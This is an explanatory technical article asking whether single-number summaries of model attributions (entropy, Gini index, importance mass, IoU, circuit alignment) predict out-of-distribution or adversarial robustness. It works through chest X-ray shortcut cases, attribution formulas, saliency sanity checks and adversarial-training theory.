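# Can scalar summaries of model explanations predict safe behaviour?

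## What an explanation score is and what it is asked to predict

An explanation score is a single number that summarises what a machine-learning model's outputs depend on. It is computed with an explanation method, which estimates which parts of an input, or which structures inside the model, mattered for an output. Researchers apply the method to many of the model's decisions and condense the results, often by averaging them. Several research groups treat these scores as predictors of how a model will behave on unfamiliar data, and some present them as safety tests. The idea is appealing because ordinary model testing has a weakness, as a medical example shows.

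### Two classifiers with the same test accuracy

Suppose two image classifiers detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Both learned from the same X-rays from two hospitals, and they are equally accurate on test images. Classifier A responds to the hazy patches that infection leaves in the lungs. Classifier B responds to a metal token in the corner of the image, which technicians at one of the hospitals use to mark the patient's left or right side. That hospital treats far more pneumonia than the other, so the token is a strong predictor of pneumonia in these images. Classifier B fails at a third hospital, where technicians use a different marker, while A still works.

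The pair simplifies a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34 per cent of the images carried a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent did. A pneumonia detector trained on both collections did worse on images from Indiana. The researchers discovered the token through a separate network trained to identify the hospital, so they did not observe a pneumonia detector using it. Most regions of a radiograph were also enough, on their own, to identify the hospital.

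A shortcut is a cue, like the token, that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to shortcuts. For example, networks fail to recognise cows on a beach, and language models pick out the right argument by detecting the word "not".

Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside before training. Such data are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the training data in every systematic respect. In the X-ray case, the token accompanies pneumonia as often in the test images as in the training images, so a rule based on the token passes the test. Geirhos and colleagues give another example, a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In its training images, stars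 always appear at the top right or bottom left. A rule based on shape would pass the usual test, but so would one based on position or on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Only out-of-distribution data, which differ from the training data in some systematic way, can distinguish the three rules. When the shapes appear in new positions, the network does no better than guessing, because it had learned position.

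Even a careful training process may not settle on the better rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point may score the same on the test and then behave differently in use. If the developer looks only at test accuracy, luck determines which of the tied models training returns.

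The obvious remedy is a harder test. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds of stress test: breaking results down by subgroup, testing on data from a changed source, or altering one thing in an image and checking how the output changes. Painting out the token would immediately distinguish A from B, but someone has to suspect the token first. Data from the hospital that will use the model may also not exist yet when the developer must decide. The developer can produce an explanation with only the model and the images already at hand.

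### What an explanation adds

The most common form of explanation is attribution, which gives each input feature a number that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes attribution methods similarly and calls explainability crucial to evaluating the safety of AI systems. The features are words or pieces of words in a text, and pixels in an image. A saliency map shows an image's attributions as a picture that highlights the influential pixels. On the X-rays, a good map would highlight the lungs for classifier A and the corner for classifier B.

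Saliency maps have exposed shortcuts in practice. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that other groups had published and found that its saliency maps often highlighted the markers for left and right. When they swapped markers between images, the detector's output shifted accordingly. This test was as important as the maps because it checked the explanation against the model's behaviour.

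That check concerns faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the output really depends on. Plausibility is how well it matches what a human would expect, and an explanation can have one without the other. A faithful map of classifier B looks wrong to a radiologist, and this reveals the classifier's fault. A method that highlighted the lungs for both classifiers would produce plausible maps but hide the fault. *ExSum* (2022) argues that for some models a correct explanation should agree poorly with human expectation. Low agreement can therefore result from a bad model or a bad explanation method, and one cannot tell which from the agreement score alone.

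Some shortcuts also have no location for a map to show. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) distinguishes localised shortcuts, such as a red square placed on the image, from diffuse ones, such as noise spread evenly over it. The hospital signature that Zech and colleagues found is largely diffuse.

### Three kinds of score

Reading thousands of maps by eye is slow, and two readers may disagree, so researchers have tried three ways of summarising maps with a number.

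Scores of spread and sparsity measure how attribution is distributed across features, regardless of which features receive it. Spread is how evenly attribution covers the features, and sparsity is how far it is concentrated on a few of them. *TriGuard* (2025), which aims to test model safety, uses entropy, which is low when a few features carry most of the attribution and high when the attribution is diffuse or noisy. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, where a higher value means a sparser explanation. These scores need no human annotation, but they don't capture the difference between the two classifiers in the X-ray case. They could even be misleading there, because Classifier B's attributions are concentrated in one corner and B could easily score as the sparser of the two.

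Agreement scores measure how far attributions overlap with the evidence a human has marked, called a rationale. A radiologist might outline the diseased tissue, or a reader might underline the sentence that answers a question. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) uses a simple version called importance mass, the share of total attribution that falls inside the rationale. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, aggregate such overlaps over many inputs to describe the model as a whole. If the attributions are faithful, A would score well and B badly. These scores require annotation, and they assume that the annotator knows where the evidence lies. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine one may want a model to improve on human performance, and such a model could have good reasons to depend on something no radiologist would mark.

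A third approach examines the model's internal structure instead of its input features. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extracts a circuit for each class, a sparse network of neurons and connections that carries the prediction. Its score is high when each class keeps a similar circuit across different kinds of image and different classes have different circuits. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on strings of brackets. The training strings fit both a rule that requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and a stricter rule that also requires them to nest properly. The researchers look for attention heads, components that weigh the parts of an input against one another, whose pattern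 tracks the nesting. They use this to forecast which rule the model will apply to strings where the rules disagree. They do not require the pattern to cause the behaviour, which is a fair standard for prediction but a weak one for anyone who wants to repair the model.

### Three uses

The least demanding use of a score is to diagnose one model. A developer finds that little attribution falls inside the rationales, looks at the maps, and tests the suspicion by altering images. The score only has to help the developer decide where to look, and a false alarm wastes some time. This score summarises many of the model's decisions, unlike the heatmap that a hospital displays beside each prediction. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) states the assumption behind such displays, that a reader will notice when the model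 relies on the wrong part of the image. That assumption is about single errors, and a score that ranks whole models correctly could still be useless for detecting them.

Using a score to select models requires more of it, because it has to rank models correctly when their test accuracy is similar. A team with several such finished models deploys the one with the best score, which makes the score a selection target. In a poster on explanation alignment, Boggust, Bang and Satyanarayan describe two highly accurate detectors of smiling faces, one that relies heavily on the mouth and one that hardly uses it, and suggest that the choice between them can take this difference into account.

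In training, the score or something close to it becomes part of what the learning process optimises. Right-reasons training, named after *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), penalises a model for depending on inputs that a human has marked as irrelevant. The developer now wants to stop the model from using those inputs rather than find out whether it does, and so trains against the quantity that would have revealed the problem.

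### What could count as safe behaviour

In machine learning, any output of a model is called a prediction. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the scientific sense, in which a hypothesis yields a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. An explanation score predicts behaviour in the scientific sense if researchers can compute it first, then observe the models' behaviour on new inputs, and find that the two are correlated.

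The behaviour that a score is asked to predict varies between lines of research. Work on agreement scores mostly measures accuracy when a shortcut breaks, for example on X-rays without the token. The studies of internal structure by Banerjee and colleagues and by Li and colleagues likewise measure behaviour on out-of-distribution data. Work on spread and sparsity tends to measure resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. Honesty and refusal of harmful requests apply only to models that converse or act. The research closest to these behaviours uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as harmfulness from a language model's internal activations, or examines the reasoning that the model writes out.

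Success on one of these outcomes does not imply success on the others. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show for simple linear models that training against adversarial inputs can increase reliance on spurious features (shortcuts). A score that rewarded adversarial robustness could therefore steer a developer away from robustness to natural distribution shifts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many honesty tests for language models actually measure accuracy, and they find that larger models give more accurate answers without becoming more honest. A language model that generalises well may also answer a harmful request more competently instead of refusing it.

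Even for an X-ray classifier, out-of-distribution accuracy is only a proxy for safety, though a reasonable one, since a detector that fails unnoticed at a new hospital can harm patients. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that infers sex from the image will score well at both. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube. It could do well at many hospitals and then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis. Ross and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia risk that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk because patients with asthma had received better care. More data from hospitals with the same practice would have reinforced this error.

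Forecasting any of this from a finished or partly trained model is still hard. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that developers now routinely predict a model's loss (its average error on data like its training data), but not yet its robustness or safety-relevant behaviour.

### Before and after optimisation

The case for explanation scores depends on two questions. The first is whether, among models that developers trained and kept without regard to the score, those with better scores later behave better than their test accuracy alone would predict. The second is whether the score still predicts behaviour once developers select or train models on it, since measures tend to become less predictive when people optimise them.

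The answer to the first question can be yes when the answer to the second is no. Suppose classifier B's developer penalises any attribution in the corner of the image. B may start to use the diseased tissue, which would improve both the score and the model. It may instead start to recognise the hospital from faint traces that run through the lung region, which the radiographs in Zech and colleagues' study could well have contained. The attributions would then fall where a radiologist expects them, but the classifier would still fail at the third hospital.

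## How attributions become one number

To compute an explanation score, a developer applies an attribution method to one input, puts the attributions on a common scale, summarises them in a number, and averages that number over many inputs. Researchers do most of these steps in different ways, so two scores with the same name can differ even for the same model.

### Attribution methods

Let F(x) be the output that needs explaining, such as the probability of pneumonia, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the features of the input. The simplest attribution is the input gradient:

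aᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. It can be close to zero even for a very important feature. For example, if a lesion is so obvious that the classifier is already certain, making it slightly fainter barely changes the output.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, reduce this problem by covering the whole range between the input and a baseline b. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method accumulates the gradients along the straight line from b to x:

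aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The attributions then add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. Completeness does not single out one correct set of attributions, because other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy it and can divide the same total differently (*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, 2025).

Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the output falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with a grey square, moving it across the image to test whether a classifier was responding to the object or to its surroundings. One version of the formula, from *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023), gives a covered patch the relative fall in the output:

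a = 1 − F(x with the patch covered)/F(x)

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME generates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Because the copies are random, the attributions have sampling error, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

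SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. The features are players and the output is their joint payout. Imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order; the attribution of feature i is the average change in the output when i joins:

aᵢ = average over all orders of [F(earlier features and i) − F(earlier features)]

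*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Exact calculation is rarely feasible, since even 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) says that the approximations assume, among other things, that the features are independent.

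Image studies also use *Grad-CAM* (2016), which combines the gradients with the activations of a network's last convolutional layer. That layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, so the maps show smooth, coarse regions instead of scattered points.

### From attributions to a score

Raw attributions vary in size from one input to the next. Most scores therefore begin by turning them into shares of the total:

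pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The shares are never negative and they add up to 1. Taking absolute values treats evidence for the output and evidence against it alike.

Scores of spread and sparsity need nothing more than these shares. Entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and runs from 0, when one feature has all the attribution, to ln n, when all n features have equal shares. The unit is the nat. For the Gini index, sort the shares from smallest to largest and call them q₁, …, qₙ. Then, in the form that *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* gives,

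G = 1 − 2 Σₖ qₖ (n − k + 0.5)/n

This is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 − 1/n when one feature has everything.

*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, uses both entropy and the Gini index to measure how concise an explanation is, but the two do not always rank explanations the same way. Suppose one explanation of four features gives two of them 0.5 each, and another gives one feature 0.8 and splits the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other three. The first is more concise by entropy, where lower is more concise (0.69 against 0.72), but the second is more concise by the Gini index, where higher is (0.55 against 0.50).

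Agreement scores also need the rationale, written here as a set of features R. In this notation, importance mass is

M = Σ pᵢ, over the features i in R

Intersection over union compares two regions. It requires a threshold that turns the attributions into a set S of selected features, and then divides the size of the overlap by the size of the combined region:

IoU = |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S|

The pointing game is a cruder measure that scores an input 1 if the feature with the largest attribution lies in R, and 0 otherwise. Bang and colleagues explain that a model that uses only a small part of the marked object can do well in the pointing game but badly on IoU. A single stray pixel with a very high attribution makes the model fail the pointing game but hardly affects IoU.

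### The same sparsity with different evidence

An X-ray might have four features: the lesion, a hospital tag like the metal token described earlier, the ribs and the background. Model A gives 0.7 of the attribution to the lesion, Model B gives 0.7 to the tag, and both give 0.1 to each of the other three features.

Both models have the same sorted shares, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The sum in the Gini formula is (0.1 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5)/4 = 0.275, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.45 for both. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.94 nats, out of a possible 1.39. Only the scores that use the rationale, which here is the lesion, differ between the models.

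| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Importance mass on the lesion | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| IoU, selecting the top feature | 1 | 0 |
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 |

Entropy and the Gini index do not show which features a model uses. Entropy adds up the same function of every feature's share of the attribution, and the Gini index sorts the shares before using them, so neither changes when two features swap shares. The same is true of any other score that ignores which feature has which share, such as the largest share or the number of features needed to reach 90 per cent of the attribution.

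It could still predict behaviour indirectly if models that use shortcuts tended to have either more or less concentrated attributions than other models. But there is no general reason to expect either, since some shortcuts are localised, like the tag, and others are diffuse.

The same name can refer to different scores. In *xai_evals* (2025), a software toolkit, "sparseness" means the proportion of features whose attribution is exactly zero. Models A and B both score 0 by that definition but 0.45 on the Gini index, which other authors also call sparseness. The toolkit uses "complexity" for the proportion of features whose attribution is not zero, whereas *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) uses it for entropy.

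### Averaging over inputs

The last step is usually to take the mean over N inputs, (1/N) Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the score of input i. For the pointing game, the mean is the fraction of inputs on which the top feature lies in the rationale.

A mean can hide the cases that matter most. One model might place 0.4 of its attribution on the lesion in every image. Another might place 0.7 there in half the images and 0.1 in the rest, perhaps because the rest carry a tag. Both have an average importance mass of 0.4, but only the second makes little use of the lesion for one group of patients. Reporting the lowest scores, or the scores for each subgroup, would show the difference.

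The order of averaging and computing the entropy also matters. Suppose a model puts all its attribution on one feature for half the inputs and on a second feature for the other half. The entropy is 0 for each input, so the average entropy is also 0. Averaging the attributions first and then computing the entropy gives ln 2, or about 0.69. *Concise Explanations* uses both kinds of average. It averages the Gini index over the test set to compare the sparsity of models, and it averages each feature's absolute attributions in tabular data to find out which features matter overall. Averaging by feature suits tables, where a column means the same thing for every input, but not photographs, where the object's position varies from one image to the next.

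### How the choices change the score

Attributions can depend heavily on the method and the baseline, as a simple model shows. Suppose the model's output is the brightness of the lesion plus the brightness of the tag, F = x₁ + x₂, weighting them equally. In one image, the lesion has a brightness of 0.3 and the tag is pure white, with a brightness of 1. The gradient is 1 for both features. Because the gradient is constant along the path, the integrated gradient for each feature is its value minus its baseline.

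| Attribution method | Lesion | Tag | Importance mass on the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.3 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.7 | 0 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same model and image but a different baseline. With a white baseline, the tag does not differ from the baseline, so it receives no attribution and the agreement score is perfect. Each row correctly describes the change in the output from its baseline, but importance mass does not record which baseline the developer chose.

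Normalisation can matter as much. The lesion's attribution is negative in the mid-grey row, so its share drops from 0.29 to 0 if the developer keeps only positive attributions, as *LaFAM* (2024) does for its version of importance mass. Researchers disagree on this step. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses Quantus, a widely used library of such metrics, but turns off absolute values for every metric except one.

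IoU also depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would select all four features for both model A and model B, and each would score 0.25. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives an example in which the threshold hides the attribution on a second object. Each pixel of the first object has an attribution of 1, each pixel of the second has 0.8, and the background has almost none. The importance mass is 0.75 on the first object and 0.24 on the second. If the threshold selects as many pixels as the first object contains, IoU is 1 for the first object and 0 for the second.

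The number also depends on earlier choices. One is the size of the patch used for occlusion. *Grad-CAM* tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Another is which output to explain. *Concise Explanations* explains the probability of the correct class for its image models, while Bang and colleagues use the predicted class when they apply Grad-CAM. These classes differ whenever the model is wrong. Image size also affects entropy, whose maximum is 9.7 nats for a 128 by 128 pixel image and 10.8 for a 224 by 224 one. Dividing entropy by ln n puts the two on the same scale.

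In real models, the choice of attribution method and threshold can change a score greatly. Bang and colleagues scored image classifiers for explanation alignment, their name for average agreement with human-marked evidence. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, but they used a different threshold for each method, so the gap reflects both the method and the threshold. They advise against comparing scores between convolutional networks and transformers, because plain gradients produce blocky maps for transformers. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single metric is neutral between families of attribution methods. A published score therefore means little without the settings that produced it, and a minimum acceptable score chosen for one set-up cannot be applied to another.

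### Maps that change little when the model changes

Fixing all these settings makes scores comparable, but a score describes the model only if the attributions do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, which destroyed what it had learned. A saliency map that depends on what the network learned should then change. They applied the test to Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and to smaller networks for images of digits and clothing, and measured how closely the ranking of pixels in the new map matched the ranking in the original.

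Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. The result for integrated gradients depended on the normalisation. With the signs kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird in the photograph was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

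In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95 per cent of them. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, so these networks did no better than chance on new ones. The integrated gradients changed, particularly in their signs, but the shape of the digit was still prominent. An analyst could easily have mistaken such a map for the explanation of a working model.

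Adebayo and colleagues trace this partly to the formula. Integrated gradients multiply an accumulated gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the picture itself is one of the two factors. The network's structure also contributes. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. That pattern is the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the weights are random. They also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

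The choice of baseline directly affects sparsity scores, most of which use absolute values. With a black baseline, every black pixel has an integrated gradient of zero, whatever the network's weights. If four-fifths of an image is black, the Gini index is at least 0.8 for any network with a nonzero attribution somewhere, including a random one. *Concise Explanations* acknowledges that sparse inputs such as handwritten digits produce high scores even for ordinary models, so it reports how much the Gini index rises after adversarial training instead of the index alone.

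### Tests with known evidence

The randomisation tests can show that a method is insensitive to the model, but a method that passes them may still highlight the wrong thing. To check for this, Kim and colleagues built tasks in which they knew what the model used. Each image was 64 pixels square, with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers controlled which objects determined the label, trained a network, and confirmed that its accuracy was near perfect on every combination of objects. Since the combinations differed by single objects, this accuracy showed that the network followed the intended rule.

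Two of the seven rules were simple, with a single object deciding the label, for example the presence of the large box. The other five were complex and involved several objects. In one of these, if the small box was present, the network had to report whether the large box was too, and otherwise it had to read the letter. The researchers tested ten leading attribution methods and counted a result as a success if more than half of the importance mass fell on the objects that mattered.

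For the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average. The exceptions included plain gradients, which had passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. But when irrelevant objects appeared in the image, even the better methods moved attribution onto them, although the network still ignored them. For the complex rules, integrated gradients and a few other methods only narrowly reached 0.5 on average, and none reached it when the researchers used IoU instead. Under one rule, only the box mattered in images with a large box and the letter B, but most methods gave more attribution to the letter.

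Results got worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. In the worst cases, all the methods scored far below 0.5, even for the simple rules. These tasks are artificial, and a network may distribute its reliance differently in a natural image. Still, if a method points to an irrelevant letter on a plain black background, there is little reason to trust it on a crowded X-ray, where nobody knows the true rule.

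### Salient features and informative features

A more recent experiment compares models that rely on a shortcut with models that do not. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the confounded condition, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so networks could use it as a shortcut. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third condition had no watermark. They trained 25 networks per condition, using five random starting points for each of five splits of the data.

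The shortcut affected the networks' performance, measured by AUROC (the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image). The confounded networks had an AUROC of 0.92 on data like their training data but only 0.79 on balanced data. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on both.

The researchers divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of a pixel in the whole image. This ratio is importance mass corrected for area, so a value of 1 means that the watermark receives importance in proportion to its size, and 2 means that it receives twice as much. If attributions reveal shortcuts, the ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

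With integrated gradients, the measure of attribution to the watermark averaged 1.89 on watermarked cat images for the confounded networks, only slightly higher than the 1.72 for the balanced ones. Networks trained without watermarks had the highest average, 2.44. An edge detector, which uses no network, scored 1.79. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in the measure, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained 2 to 3 per cent.

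Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly follow salience, meaning how strongly a structure stands out through brightness or sharp edges. They reversed the numerical coding of the images, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same to a human viewer, and the new networks performed almost identically to the originals. Yet for several methods, including integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced conditions, the watermark now received less attribution than the same area without it. For a method with an all-zeros baseline, the reversal changes the baseline from black to white, so this result reproduces in real networks the white baseline's effect on the tag in the two-feature model.

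A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, used the lightness of the whole image as the shortcut. The AUROC of the confounded networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a much larger drop than the watermark caused. With four of the five methods, however, the attribution to lightness mostly followed the test image's brightness, whichever networks the researchers explained.

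A feature may affect a network's output without being informative about the label. Clark and colleagues point out that a network in the balanced condition may have to detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. A network trained without watermarks may also be disturbed by one. In either case, attribution to the watermark would be faithful, but a high value would not show that the network uses the watermark as a shortcut, because networks that exploit it, remove it or are merely disturbed by it can all produce the same value. The reversed coding result is harder to explain this way, because the attributions changed while the networks' performance did not.

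The study used one standard type of convolutional network and left the attribution methods at their default settings, so other networks or better-tuned methods might do better. Its figures for explained variation also describe differences between single images, whereas an explanation score averages over many. When two models are compared on the same test images, the salience of the watermark is the same for both and partly cancels out. All five methods gave the confounded networks a higher average than the balanced ones, and with 1,440 test images the difference was too consistent to be chance. A developer comparing the two groups would have ranked them correctly, but could not have told from a single model's score of 1.89 whether that model used the shortcut.

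## Spread and sparsity as signs of robustness

Spread and sparsity scores measure how many features a model uses, not which ones, so they can predict behaviour only if that number is related to how well the model performs on altered inputs.

The usual argument for such a link is that there are fewer ways to disturb a model that uses fewer features. If a classifier responds slightly to each of 50,000 pixels, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in its output. If it ignores most of the image, an attacker has fewer pixels through which to change the output.

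### Adversarial training and sparse attributions

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training. At each step, the developer alters the training inputs, within a small limit, to make the model err as badly as possible, then updates the model to give the right answers on the altered inputs. In the most common version, each pixel may change by at most a fixed amount ε, called the budget.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* analyses the simplest case, a one-layer model that multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker does the most damage by moving each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which shifts the sum by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The paper then works out how a training step changes the weights on average. For a group of features that is independent of the others among inputs with the same label,

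average growth of the weights ≤ c (s − ε)

Here s measures the association between these features and the label, and c is never negative. If s is smaller than ε, the weights shrink towards zero. Ordinary training shrinks them much less, so many weak features can keep sizeable weights. In a one-layer model, sparse weights lead directly to sparse integrated gradients.

The experiments compared adversarial training with ordinary training, and with ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (L1). The image models were convolutional networks, and the models for tabular data (on mushrooms and spam email) were logistic regressions. The table shows how much adversarial training and the L1 penalty each raised the average Gini index of the integrated gradients relative to ordinary training, and by how many percentage points each lowered accuracy.

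| Data | Gini rise, adversarial training | Accuracy cost | Gini rise, L1 penalty | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

On the tabular data, the two methods were about equally effective. On images, adversarial training raised the Gini index roughly four to fifteen times as much as the other method did, so sparse weights do not guarantee sparse attributions in a deep network.

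### Where the sparsity comes from

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with two layers. They consider a network f that separates two classes, 0 and 1, and they start from the fact that, for certain loss functions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an extra penalty:

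average loss + ε × (average harmful change in f within the budget)/ε

The harmful change is the largest rise in f that the attacker can cause for an input of class 0, and the largest fall for an input of class 1. Dividing this change by the budget ε gives a rate, which remains well defined as ε becomes very small.

The next step is to find that value. Over a tiny range, f is nearly linear, so changing each feature by δᵢ changes the output by about Σ δᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ. If each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, the attacker's best choice is ε or −ε, depending on the sign of the gradient. The output then changes by

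ε Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

The penalty per unit of budget is therefore the sum of the absolute gradients, known as their L1 norm. As ε shrinks, the penalty becomes too weak to compete with accuracy, but it still decides between classifiers that are equally accurate. Lunk and colleagues prove that, in the limit, training picks from the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss one that minimises

average of Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| + α × complexity of f

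The complexity term measures how large the network's weights need to be, and α is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) relative to ε.

An L1 penalty favours sparsity because reducing a gradient by a given amount lowers the penalty equally whether the gradient is large or small. It therefore pushes small gradients towards zero as strongly as large ones. A penalty on squared gradients pushes more weakly as a gradient approaches zero, so many small gradients remain.

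The theorem holds only when the amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit, ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, and training comes very close to the best possible solution. It does not cover deeper networks, and the equivalence with standard adversarial training is exact only for particular losses. The experiments suggest that the effect is more general. In deep networks trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the L1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of gradients below various thresholds.

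Smaller gradients fall below a fixed threshold even if their distribution has not changed, so the researchers also used Hoyer's index, which ignores overall size:

(√n − Σ|aᵢ|/√Σaᵢ²)/(√n − 1)

The index is 0 when all n attributions are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 after training with the penalty from the theory. It also rose with the budget in the deep networks. However, very few gradients in the ImageNet network were exactly zero, and most were just extremely small, so a score that counts exact zeros, like "sparseness" in the toolkit described earlier, would hardly show the effect.

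### From sparsity back to robustness

The derivation shows that robust training can produce sparse gradients. But a developer who treats sparsity as a sign of robustness assumes the converse, that models with sparse attributions tend to be robust, regardless of how they became sparse.

Lunk and colleagues found that training can affect a network's robustness while barely changing its sparsity. They trained networks against attackers with a limit on the overall size of the change, √Σδᵢ², instead of on each pixel. The corresponding penalty, √Σ(∂f/∂xᵢ)², does not favour zeros. Unlike weight decay, this training affected accuracy under attack. It also changed the L1 norm of the gradients, but sparsity, measured by Hoyer's index, hardly changed and even fell when the limit was larger. A developer who relied on sparsity would therefore miss the training's effect on robustness.

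*Concise Explanations* covers the opposite case, sparsity without adversarial training, in its models with an L1 penalty. Its main comparison reports their sparsity and ordinary accuracy but not their accuracy under attack. Even accuracy under attack might not show whether sparsity makes a model robust. The deep networks with an L1 penalty were barely sparser than ordinary ones. The logistic regressions were sparser, but in a one-layer model the L1 penalty restrains Σ|wᵢ|, which also determines how much an attacker can shift the output. If they were robust, the reason could be their small total weight instead of their sparsity.

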